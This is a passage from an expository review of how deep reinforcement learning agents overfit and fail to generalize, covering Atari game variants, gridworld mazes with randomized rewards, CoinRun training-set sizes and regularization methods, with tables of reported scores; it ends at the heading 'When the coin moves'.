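DQN scored 19 in ordinary Pong and −15 in a variant, while a random agent scored about −20.6 in both. DQN's lead over the random agent fell by 86%, from 39.6 points to 5.6.

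The table gives original and variant scores for some of the games. The agents' scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random agent on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball recolored | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 | 1 |
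| Boxing, player recolored | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 1 |
| Frostbite, ice aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 | 656 |

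IMPALA held up best overall, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison. Nine of these are real losses, and the tenth, Bowling, is an artifact of the formula. With only two pins on the lane, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but a random agent's rose from 63 to 90, so IMPALA fell further behind random play.

On the wider set of variants, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players because it scored very high in some games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that network design matters more than the learning algorithm. The evidence for this is shaky, because the main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether their PPO agents used a network like IMPALA's.

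Scores depended heavily on exactly what changed. In Breakout, PPO scored 413 when all the bricks turned red, slightly more than before, but only 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. In River Raid, a flying game, a new colour scheme cut DQN's score from 14,030 to 439, below the 1,476 that a random agent scores.

### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is the game where the experiments best explain what went wrong. The computer opponent moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The paddle is therefore usually at about the same height as the ball, so an agent can use the height of either to decide where to move.

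Earlier work by Delfosse and others had found that agents rely on the opponent's paddle, which is hard to see by inspecting the network. Researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly. They show that the opponent's paddle matters but not how the agent uses it.

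Changing the game does reveal it. In the variant called Lazy Enemy, the opponent stands still after it hits the ball and moves again only once the agent has returned it. Delfosse and colleagues did this by comparing the ball's position at successive steps. Whenever the ball was heading for the agent, they overwrote the opponent's position with the one it had when it struck the ball. (The game stores that position in two memory cells and ignores changes to one of them, so they had to find the right one.)

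DQN, C51, PPO, i-DQN and MDQN all fell from positive scores to between −13 and −18, where −21 means losing every point. The ball still follows the same physics, so an agent that watches the ball should not be affected. IMPALA only fell from 9 to 6, so it apparently depended much less on the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO for 10 million frames on each version of Pong. Agents trained on the ordinary game scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the frozen opponent, while agents trained against the frozen opponent scored 18.1 against it. The frozen version therefore does not appear to be harder to learn, and the ball and the agent's own paddle clearly provide enough information to win.

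It is unclear whether the agent is following the opponent's paddle or mainly reacting badly to an unfamiliar picture. In ordinary Pong it hardly ever sees the ball at the top of the screen and the opponent at the bottom, so the network's output in that situation could be close to arbitrary. Either way, the agent's play depends on something that has no effect on where the ball will land.

As with the coin in CoinRun, testing on additional unmodified games would not expose this cue, because the opponent follows the same rule in all of them.

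### How people coped with the same changes

To check that their variants were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a recorded score, and then played its variant for 15 minutes. The main text gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for incomplete sessions, technical trouble or giving up on the game. The appendix does not explain the 134, so 128 is the better-supported figure.

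People's scores rose strongly in 11 games and more modestly in two. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars but also made robberies more valuable. In Ms. Pac-Man's new maze, people lost about 37% of their lead over random play, while the deep agents lost between 67% and 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, since many were already doing worse before the maze changed, or that they too had learned a safe route that the new maze did not allow.

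The study is an imperfect comparison with the agents. Everyone played the variant last, so part of the gain could be due to practice. A group that played the original three times would have shown how much practice contributed. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. A sample instruction page for Freeway also includes a hint that all the cars have stopped, which no agent received.

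People also started from much lower scores, which left them more room to improve. In Breakout, PPO scored 391 after 200 million frames, while people scored 8. In Boxing, people scored below the random agent both before and after the change, so their small gain means little. The averages are also uncertain because only eight or nine people played each game. The 95% interval for the altered Frostbite runs from about 1,400 to 15,300.

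Still, a few minutes of extra practice probably can't explain a fivefold gain in Kangaroo. The study is good evidence that most of these changes make the game easier for people. It is weaker evidence of how well people adapt without any learning, which it didn't measure.

### Agents that receive a list of objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive processed information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. If an agent gets the ball's position from a program that has already found the ball, a new colour should make no difference.

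One PPO agent withstood color changes in Breakout when its input image marked only where the objects were. It scored 259 in the ordinary game and 256 after the paddle and ball changed color, while the agent that saw the ordinary image fell from 391 to 4. The same kind of input also helped against the frozen Pong opponent, where the agent scored 12 instead of −15. SCoBots, agents that choose actions with decision trees over the properties of objects, lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games.

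Changes to the rules still caused problems. The PPO agent with marked objects scored 8,425 in Kangaroo but 0 when the enemies were removed. It had trained for only 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount. Farebrother and colleagues found that longer training lowered some scores on Freeway variants, so the shorter training may explain part of the agent's advantage.

### What a lower score can show

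Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. They argue that if a change makes a game easier and the agent still does worse, added difficulty can't be the reason, so the agent must have learned the wrong thing. This convincingly rules out difficulty, at least for the variants where people clearly improved. But an easier game can still be unfamiliar, and an agent can fail in it for several reasons.

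Memorization best explains the results in Ms. Pac-Man, where only the maze changes and the rules, dots and ghosts stay the same. In experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents trained on the original maze scored 2,312 on it but 456 on a different maze, while agents trained on the different maze scored 2,228 there. The new maze was about as easy to learn, so the skill of the agents trained on the original maze depended on its details. It is less clear that they could have done better, because an agent that trains on one maze, or a handful, gets very little information about what mazes have in common.

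Color changes are a harder problem because the ball has the same color in every training frame of Breakout, so the agent could not have learned from the training data that color is irrelevant. Its failure reflects this gap in the training data as much as any flaw in the learning. The PPO agents also saw the screen in grayscale, so a color change reached them as a change in brightness, and a ball that stands out to a person in color could be faint in gray.

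In Kangaroo, the score drops to zero because the variant removes the monkeys, which players can punch for points. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on that variant from the start, it also scored 0, because it never found its way to the joey. Donkey Kong without barrels gave the same result. So a zero in these games doesn't show that the agent memorized anything, since the variant removed the only way it had learned to earn points.

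Training a second agent on the variant is therefore a useful control. Delfosse and colleagues did this for nine variants. PPO did much better after training on the variant in seven of them, but its score stayed at zero in the other two, Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. Blüml and colleagues did not repeat this control for their larger set of games and relied instead on the comparison with people.

People are a questionable standard for judging these agents. They already know that stopped cars are harmless and that a red ball bounces like a white one, while the agents start from random weights and see only one game. If a person adapts to a variant at once, the variant is easy for someone with a lifetime of experience, but 200 million frames of the original game may not contain enough information to handle it. Blüml and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend building human-like assumptions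 into agents. The SCoBots and the agents with marked objects do this to some extent, because a person decided in advance what counts as an object.

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn without a model of the game for planning ahead, along with some object-based versions of PPO. Each agent was trained on a single version of its game, and the agents did much worse on most of the changed versions. Whatever the reason for these failures, they mean that such agents can't be relied on when their surroundings change a little. But the claim in the paper's title, that deep reinforcement learning agents "are not even close to human intelligence", is broader than this evidence. The experiments did not test what the same algorithms would learn from a game whose colors, mazes and opponents varied during training.

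## Gridworld mazes with held-out levels and random rewards

Atari games have too few versions to show how the number of training levels affects an agent. Zhang and colleagues wrote a small maze game that could supply thousands of levels, and trained agents on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. To measure how much these agents could memorize, they also made a version in which an agent could score well only by memorizing.

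### The maze game

Each maze contains five objects: two diamonds worth 1 point each, two hazards (a bomb and a thunderbolt) worth −1 point each, and a key that is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent earns the maximum return of 2.1 by collecting both diamonds, avoiding the hazards and then taking the key. It loses 0.01 points each time it walks into a wall, and 1 point if it hasn't taken the key after 200 steps. Ordinary moves carry no penalty, so the length of the route doesn't affect the return within that limit.

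The game has three types of maze. The basic maze is an empty 9 × 9 room. The blocks maze is a 13 × 13 room with eight single-cell obstacles, and the tunnel maze, also 13 × 13, has internal walls that form long corridors. The generator makes sure the agent can reach the diamonds and the key.

The agent receives the whole map at every step, with the walls, objects and its own position on separate layers. It can move in four directions or stay still. The map shows everything that matters, so missing information can't explain a low score on a new maze.

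Zhang and colleagues trained the agents with A3C, using four parallel workers. A fifth worker played only held-out levels. It repeatedly copied the latest network from the shared server and recorded its returns, but it never sent back gradients, the corrections that change the network's weights. This let them measure test performance throughout training without the held-out levels influencing what the network learned.

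Deep reinforcement learning sometimes fails completely because of an unlucky random start. The researchers therefore ran 20 training jobs for each setting, with varying network designs and learning rates, and reported the average of the three with the highest training returns. Choosing runs by training return doesn't directly favor high test scores. But the averages describe only the most successful runs, and the tables don't show how much those runs differed.

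### Training return and held-out return

The table shows the results for convolutional networks in the basic maze.

| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

All four groups of agents played their training levels perfectly. On new levels, agents trained on 10 levels usually failed, while those trained on 10,000 played perfectly. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how an agent acting at random would score. They expected a negative score because of the penalty for running out of time, which would leave an agent that stood still with −1.

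The agents trained on 10,000 levels must have succeeded by applying what they learned to new mazes, because they had seen very few of the possible ones. Even if the outer ring of the 9 × 9 room is wall, there are more than 10 billion ways to place the agent and five objects in the remaining cells, so the training levels covered at most about one in a million arrangements.

Agents needed more training levels to generalize in harder mazes. Zhang and colleagues found that in the tunnel mazes, agents needed more than 1,000 training levels before their held-out scores came close to their training scores. Training return reached the maximum in all three types of maze, so one could not tell from it that the tunnel agents generalized less well.

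A few agents with small training pools earned lower returns on held-out levels as training continued, as DQN did on the faster versions of Freeway. Most agents did not decline, especially those with larger pools, even over about a billion steps. At that length, an agent with 10 levels trains for around 100 million steps on each, while one with 10,000 levels trains for around 100,000 on each and plays new mazes far better.

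### Random rewards

The networks in deep reinforcement learning are usually smaller than those in supervised learning, so the maze agents' networks might have been too small to memorize much. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method from image classification, where some of the same researchers had shown in 2017 that networks could memorize photographs with random labels. In the mazes, they randomized the rewards:

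1. For each object in a training level, flip the sign of its reward with probability *p*.
2. Use the level's seed to decide the flips, so that an object has the same value every time the agent plays that level.
3. Rescale the rewards so that the maximum return is still 2.1. If every object has a negative reward, draw new signs.
4. Leave the held-out levels unchanged.

At *p* = 0.5, a diamond is as likely to subtract points as to add them. In one level, the agent might need to collect the first diamond and the bomb and avoid the other two objects. In the next, it might need to collect both hazards. The map looks the same as in the ordinary game and doesn't show the objects' values. To score well, the agent must recognize the level by its layout and have already learned which objects are good there. Collected objects disappear from the map, and these networks have no memory of earlier frames,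 so the agent must recognize a half-finished level from what is left.

An agent that couldn't tell levels apart could score little more than the roughly 0.1 points it would get by walking straight to the key. The convolutional networks scored far higher on their training levels. The table gives the training return followed by the held-out return.

| Training levels | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 |
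|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1, −0.3 | 2.1, −0.8 | 2.1, −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1, 0.9 | 2.1, −0.3 | 2.1, −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0, 1.1 | 2.0, 0.3 | 2.0, −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.6, 1.5 | 1.2, 0.5 | 1.2, −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels at *p* = 0.5, the agents had to learn the outcomes of about 4,000 coin flips, and their training returns still came within 0.1 of the maximum. With 10,000 levels, the convolutional networks averaged a training return of 1.2 and the fully connected networks 1.3, so they had memorized a substantial part of the pool. Their held-out returns were slightly below zero, as expected when the training levels don't show which objects are good in new levels.

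Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower training return with 10,000 levels to limited capacity, which is plausible because larger networks reached 1.6. But the agents also had less practice on each level, and learning one level may interfere with learning another. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) describes such interference in supervised learning, where training examples share the same updates and learning one can slow the learning of others. The score of 1.2 is therefore better read as a minimum for what these networks can store.

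The column for *p* = 0.2 shows agents combining a general rule with memorized exceptions. By a rough calculation, an agent that always took both diamonds and avoided both hazards would average about 1.2 on those training levels. With 10,000 levels, the agents scored 1.6, so they must have memorized some of the levels where that rule fails. They also scored 1.5 on held-out levels, so they had clearly learned that diamonds are usually good. (The small difference between the two scores doesn't measure the generalization gap in the usual sense, because the held-out levels have ordinary rewards and the rule always works there.)

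At *p* = 0.4, diamonds are still good more often than not, and an agent that followed the rule would score the full 2.1 on held-out levels. But following the rule earns very little reward in training at this *p*, and agents trained on 10,000 levels scored only 0.5 on new ones.

### What random rewards reveal about ordinary training

The random-reward experiment shows that these networks are large enough to overfit, and that this learning algorithm can train them to memorize hundreds or thousands of levels. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards got nearly the same training return as agents trained on 1,000 ordinary mazes, so a perfect training return on the ordinary mazes isn't enough to show that an agent has learned the rules.

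The convolutional networks trained on 10,000 ordinary levels scored 2.1 on new mazes, although they had the same capacity as those trained with random rewards, so the experiment does not show that agents memorize whenever they can. With ordinary rewards, one rule about diamonds and hazards works in every level, so a network can earn a full score without storing anything about individual levels. *Memorization in image classification* distinguishes a network's capacity to memorize from the solution it reaches in training, and notes that networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise.

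An agent can also learn something general while it memorizes. Zhang and colleagues examined one agent they had trained on 1,000 levels with completely random rewards. On a training level where each hazard added a point and each diamond subtracted one, it went to the hazards and then the key. When they moved its starting position, it still navigated the maze easily. It had learned to navigate, which is useful in any maze, but had memorized what the objects were worth in each level. It would score poorly on new levels only because those values would not carry over.

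The agents trained on 10 ordinary levels had low returns on held-out levels, which is the evidence that they memorized their training levels. The random-reward test makes memorization more credible by showing that the agents had more than enough capacity for it, but the test can't show how they used that capacity.

### Random starts and sticky actions

Atari researchers had introduced random starts and sticky actions to catch methods like the Brute, which replays action sequences. Zhang and colleagues first used both techniques in training, to see if they would keep agents from memorizing. For random starts, they kept the walls and objects of each level and placed the agent in a random cell. For sticky actions, they used a stickiness of 0.25.

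In the basic maze, either method improved held-out returns a little, as did the two combined, but the agents could still learn random rewards almost perfectly. In the blocks maze, the combination made it harder to fit a large number of random levels. In the tunnel maze, it had no clear effect on training returns, and although held-out returns also rose, the agents still overfitted badly. A3C agents already choose their actions partly at random during training, and that had not prevented memorization either.

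They then tested whether the same methods could detect overfitting. They trained agents without these methods and added the randomness only when testing the agents on their training levels. In the basic maze, agents trained on 10 levels kept high scores under sticky actions, random starts or both, although they failed on held-out levels.

For example, one agent trained on 10 tunnel mazes normally finished one of its training levels in about 31 steps. With sticky actions, it tried to turn right, but the game repeated its previous move and carried it one cell further up. It moved back down and tried again, but the game pushed it too far down. It corrected again and finished in about 45 steps with both diamonds, losing only a few hundredths of a point for bumping into walls.

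The agent could recover because it had probably been in those neighboring cells before. Its random choices in training often took it off the best route, and it learned what to do from there. Zhang and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table. The agent has learned responses for the cells on and around the route in each of the ten levels, and a single wrong move rarely takes it outside those cells.

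When placed in the bottom right corner of the same maze, far from its usual route, however, the same agent stayed there for the entire episode and walked into walls about 134 times. Starting from that corner, an agent trained on 10,000 levels collected a diamond and the key in nine steps. It left the other diamond behind, which is not optimal, but it could clearly navigate.

Random starts can therefore reveal overfitting in an agent that has learned only the area around its routes. They don't reveal it in the agent with random rewards described above, which could navigate from anywhere but still depended entirely on memorized values. Nor do they reveal it in the 10-level agents in the basic maze, probably because an agent visits nearly every cell of an empty room in training. Zhang and colleagues chose these example mazes as illustrations and based their conclusions on the average scores.

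Their main version of sticky actions is gentler than the one described for Atari. It repeats the action the agent *chose* one step earlier, so a new decision is never more than one step late. Even at a stickiness of 0.99, the agent with 10 tunnel levels could finish its training level with both diamonds, because the right move one step ago is usually still a good move. The Atari version, which they also tried, stops every agent at high stickiness because the game begins with "stay" and keeps repeating it.

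Neither version separated good agents from overfitted ones. In the basic maze, the curves of score against stickiness looked almost the same for agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000, although their held-out returns differed by more than 2 points. Sticky actions can also lower a good agent's score. In one episode, they pushed the agent trained on 10,000 levels onto a hazard, and it lost a point.

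### Fully connected and convolutional networks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the grid, so a diamond produces the same response in one corner as in another. A fully connected network has separate weights for each cell, so what it learns about a diamond in one place doesn't automatically apply elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues compared the two, along with larger convolutional networks with more layers and filters.

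The table gives held-out returns in the basic maze with ordinary rewards. Every group had a training return of 2.1.

| Training levels | Fully connected | Convolutional | Larger convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The larger convolutional networks memorized more than the fully connected networks, reaching a training return of 1.6 compared with 1.3 with 10,000 levels at *p* = 0.5. They still did better on new levels when the rewards were ordinary. Having more room to memorize therefore doesn't explain why the fully connected networks generalize worse, even though they fit random rewards slightly better than the ordinary convolutional networks did.

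Zhang and colleagues explain this by inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others. In the ordinary game, an object's value doesn't depend on where it is, and a convolutional network processes objects the same way everywhere. The network can therefore easily represent a rule that works in all mazes, even if it has enough capacity to memorize instead. With random rewards, no such rule exists, so the advantage disappears.

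The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The networks differ in depth and number of weights as well as in whether they share filters across the grid. Random rewards remove the independence of value and position, but they also completely break the link between an object's type and its value. A more direct test would make value depend on position in a learnable way, for instance by making diamonds good only in the left half of the room. If inductive bias explains the convolutional networks' lead, they should lose much of it in this test. The paper leaves open how to measure whether a network's bias matches a task.

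Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives an example of how easily such comparisons mislead. In a 7 × 7 gridworld with 64 training maps, a network with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without. The network with memory was also about four times larger and could keep track of time in a game whose reward shrinks with every step, so the gap did not necessarily come from remembering what was out of view. A memory-free network of the same size as the one with memory came within 3.3 points of it on new maps when given the current time step.

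That experiment also gives some idea of how much noise to expect. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in final success takes about ten pairs of training runs. The number won't transfer exactly to another game, but averages of the best three runs out of 20 are weak evidence for differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between network types. The rise from −0.1 to 2.1 with more training levels is too large and regular to be explained by noise.

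### Later gridworld experiments

Recent gridworld agents still do worse on new levels than on their training levels when the number of training levels is limited. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of Four Rooms, in which walls divide a grid into four connected rooms and the agent has to reach a goal. In each training episode, a separate exploring agent moved around for a while first, so the PPO agents took over from varied positions, much as they would with random starts. Over 20 runs, the agents averaged 0.92 on their training levels and 0.74 on new ones.

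In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) trained agents on 12 × 12 grids with patches of lava, using either 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 fixed grids or a new grid in every episode. After training on 50 grids, an agent based on DQN, which does not plan ahead, did well on those grids and badly on new ones. It improved with more training grids but matched Zhao's planning agent only when it trained on a new grid in every episode. Part of the shortfall reflects a change in the amount of lava, which was higher or lower in the test grids than in the training grids.

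Which layouts an agent trains on may matter as much as how many. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), adding a second layout to PPO's training raised its success rate from 34.3% to 57.9% with the same total amount of practice. Adding a group of layouts where robots often conflict, instead of the second layout, gave only 9.7%. The paper presents these figures as indications, since confirming them would take repeated training runs from different random starts.

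## CoinRun: the gap as training levels increase

In the maze experiments, each training set was ten times the size of the last, so they give only a rough idea of how many levels an agent needs. Cobbe and colleagues measured the gap at more closely spaced training set sizes with CoinRun, a platform game they designed for this purpose. CoinRun is also closer to an ordinary video game than the mazes, because the agent sees a color image and has to avoid moving enemies.

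### The game and the experiment

An episode ends when the agent collects the coin at the far right of the level, touches an obstacle or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. The coin is the only reward, so an agent's average return measures the share of levels it completes. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin.

CoinRun generates each level from a seed. It picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the difficulty affects the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image centered on its character. A single image can't show how fast the character is moving, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the corner to represent its horizontal and vertical speed.

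"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" used eight CoinRun training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth that was practically unbounded, with a new random seed for every episode. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of levels. The paper repeated the whole experiment five times, with new training sets each time, and measured each score over 10,000 episodes without further learning.

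They also compared two networks. The smaller one has three convolutional layers and copies the design that Mnih and colleagues used for DQN. The larger one comes from IMPALA and contains residual blocks, groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input. (Only the network comes from IMPALA, since PPO did the training in both cases.)

The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

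| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | Gap | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
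| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.70 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. Many of the new levels are easy, which may be why the agents did not fail completely, but the paper doesn't break the scores down by difficulty or give a random agent's score for comparison.

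The last row shows roughly how noisy the results are. An agent with an unbounded training set plays new levels in both columns, so its true gap should be zero. The measured gaps are 0.83 and −0.18, so differences of less than a point elsewhere in the table mean little.

### A smaller gap with a lower test score

The IMPALA network trained on 2,000 levels does better on new levels than the small network trained on 16,000, despite having a larger gap. In 1,000 new levels, the IMPALA network would fail about 91 times and the small network about 124 times. The IMPALA network's gap is 6.90 points, about four times the small network's gap of 1.66 points.

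As the number of training levels rises from 100 to 4,000, the small network's gap shrinks by about 21 points. Its held-out score rises by 12 points and its training score falls by 9, so almost half of the reduction comes from doing worse on the training levels. The IMPALA network's gap shrinks by 31 points over the same range, and 29 of those come from a higher held-out score.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried an even larger version of the IMPALA network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. It generalized better still, but further increases in size brought diminishing returns and much longer training times. This agrees with the maze results for larger convolutional networks. However, the advantage depends on having enough training levels. With only 100, the two CoinRun networks have practically the same held-out score.

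### What the curve measures

Total practice is the same for every agent in the table, so an agent with more levels gets less practice on each one. In the post that announced CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues put the average episode at 100 steps, which makes 256 million steps about 2.6 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels therefore plays each of them around 25,600 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels plays each around 160 times. With the unbounded set, it sees roughly 2 million levels once each. (The post says that agents see each level in the fixed sets thousands to millions of times. That fits the number of steps per level better than the number of episodes.)

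The curve compares agents given the same total amount of training, divided among different numbers of levels. Held-out scores keep rising even as practice per level falls by a factor of 160, which is good evidence that variety helps more than repetition in playing new levels. But the curve doesn't show how each agent would score if it trained until it stopped improving. The small network's training score of 89% with 16,000 levels could be due to a network that is too small, training that is too short, or both.

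Agents can also be compared by how fast they improve on the unbounded set, where every level is new and the training score is therefore a kind of test. The IMPALA network also learned much faster than the small one there. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that better settings can speed up learning without helping the agent generalize from a limited number of levels. They preferred to train on a fixed set and proposed 500 levels as a standard benchmark, because agents overfit clearly at that size.

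### RandomMazes and CoinRun-Platforms

The number of levels needed to close the gap depends heavily on the game. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in two other games that require the agent to explore and to remember where it has been. For these, they gave the IMPALA network an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next.

In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 steps to find the goal of a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. It sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it, while the agents of Zhang and colleagues saw their whole maze. After 256 million steps on 1,000 levels, agents completed 92.09% of their training mazes and 68.13% of new ones. With 16,000 levels, the scores were 99.19% and 87.49%, a gap of almost 12 points. The gap fell to about one point only at 64,000 levels, where the scores were 98.64% and 97.71%. In CoinRun, the IMPALA network's gap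 was already within two points at 4,000 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that having to memorize and recall past experience makes generalization harder, and they question whether LSTMs are well suited to it. They didn't test agents with other kinds of memory, or agents that could see the whole maze, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

CoinRun-Platforms has several coins scattered across the platforms of a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. Because the game is much harder, each agent trained for 2 billion steps.

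| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| Unbounded | 15.96 | 15.89 |

Agents trained on 100 levels earned more than six times as much reward on those levels as on new ones. The gap had almost disappeared by 6,400 training levels, but the held-out return was still well below what agents reached with more training levels. If Cobbe and colleagues had reported only the gap, the last five rows of the table would have looked nearly the same.

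### Why training scores can rise again

In supervised learning, a model usually fits its training data less well as the amount of data grows. Training return in CoinRun-Platforms follows this pattern at first, falling from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600. It then rises to 15.96 for agents that never saw the same level twice, so these agents did better in training than agents that could practise the same 100 levels repeatedly.

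Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum. Some randomly generated levels are much easier than others, and an agent can use the easy ones to learn how to jump between platforms or avoid a monster. If these skills carry over to the harder training levels, the agent doesn't have to learn each level separately. A larger training set makes the agent more likely to learn such skills, which raises its training score as well as its test score.

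This would also explain the dip in the middle. An agent with 100 levels can memorize much about each. One with 1,600 has 16 times as many levels to memorize in the same number of steps, and may still see too little variety to learn the general skills well. The agents were also still improving when training stopped, so the training scores in the table partly measure how fast they learned. On the unbounded set, they needed about 6 billion steps to level off, at a return of around 20.

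The curriculum explanation is plausible, but Cobbe and colleagues didn't test it directly. They could have compared training sets of the same size, one with mixed difficulty and one with only hard levels. Training scores also rose in RandomMazes, from 92.09% with 1,000 levels to 98.47% with 8,000. Difficulty varies widely there too, since a maze three cells wide is far easier than one 25 cells wide.

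### Regularization and random actions

Collecting more levels isn't always possible, so Cobbe and colleagues also looked for methods that generalize better from 500 training levels. They used the IMPALA network with three residual blocks, which completed 80.25% of new levels without any of these methods.

L2 regularization and dropout both reduced the gap noticeably, as the Atari experiments of Farebrother and colleagues would suggest. L2 regularization worked best with a penalty of 10⁻⁴, and dropout with 10% of units set to zero. Dropout helped less, even though those agents trained for twice as long. Data augmentation and batch normalization, two other methods from image recognition, also produced clear improvements. Data augmentation changes the training images so that the network can't rely on incidental details. Here it covered random rectangles of each image with random colors. Batch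 normalization rescales the outputs of each convolutional layer using their mean and variance in the current batch.

Making the agent's actions more random helped most. In one version, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one with probability ε at every step. In the other, Cobbe and colleagues increased PPO's entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favors policies that spread their probability over several actions. Both methods improved generalization by a similar amount.

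These agents trained for 512 million steps, while the agents with L2 regularization trained for 256 million, so the ranking is not strictly like for like. It is also based on three to five runs per setting, all with the same 500 levels.

Combining data augmentation, batch normalization and L2 regularization worked only slightly better than using the best of them alone, which suggests that they address similar causes of overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues also had little success combining random actions with the other methods, and didn't know why.

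Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, suggest why methods that add noise inside the network, such as dropout, work less well in reinforcement learning. Because the agent collects its own data, a bad move caused by dropout can end an episode before the agent sees the rest of the level. Noise in the value function, which the agent uses to judge its actions, also makes the updates less reliable.

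The noise also disturbs a ratio that PPO uses to limit how far the policy moves:

$$c_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^r_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy PPO is updating and π<sup>r</sup><sub>θ</sub> is the policy that collected the data. If the network hasn't changed, the ratio should be 1. But suppose the network gives an action a probability of 0.6 during data collection and 0.3 during the update because dropout disables different units. The ratio is then 0.5, as if the policy had changed a lot, even though the weights are the same.

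Igl and colleagues therefore switch the noise off while the agent collects data and estimates values. They compute the policy update as a mixture of one version with noise and one without, which keeps some of the regularizing effect. Combined with a penalty that makes the network discard unneeded information about the image, this method clearly outperformed earlier results on CoinRun.

Their account fits the weak results for dropout, but it less easily explains the results for random actions. Random actions can also end an episode early, yet they improved generalization more than any other remedy. Unlike dropout, though, they do not alter the network's own probabilities and value estimates.

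The result also contrasts with the earlier mazes, where sticky actions and random starts raised held-out scores only a little. Both groups say that the effect of added randomness depends on the task. Cobbe and colleagues expect it to help less in games that are already highly random, but this can't explain the contrast, because moves in the mazes had predictable results. The experiments also used different learning algorithms, and sticky actions repeat an earlier choice instead of drawing a new one at random. Neither group tested which of these differences matters.

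### When the coin moves

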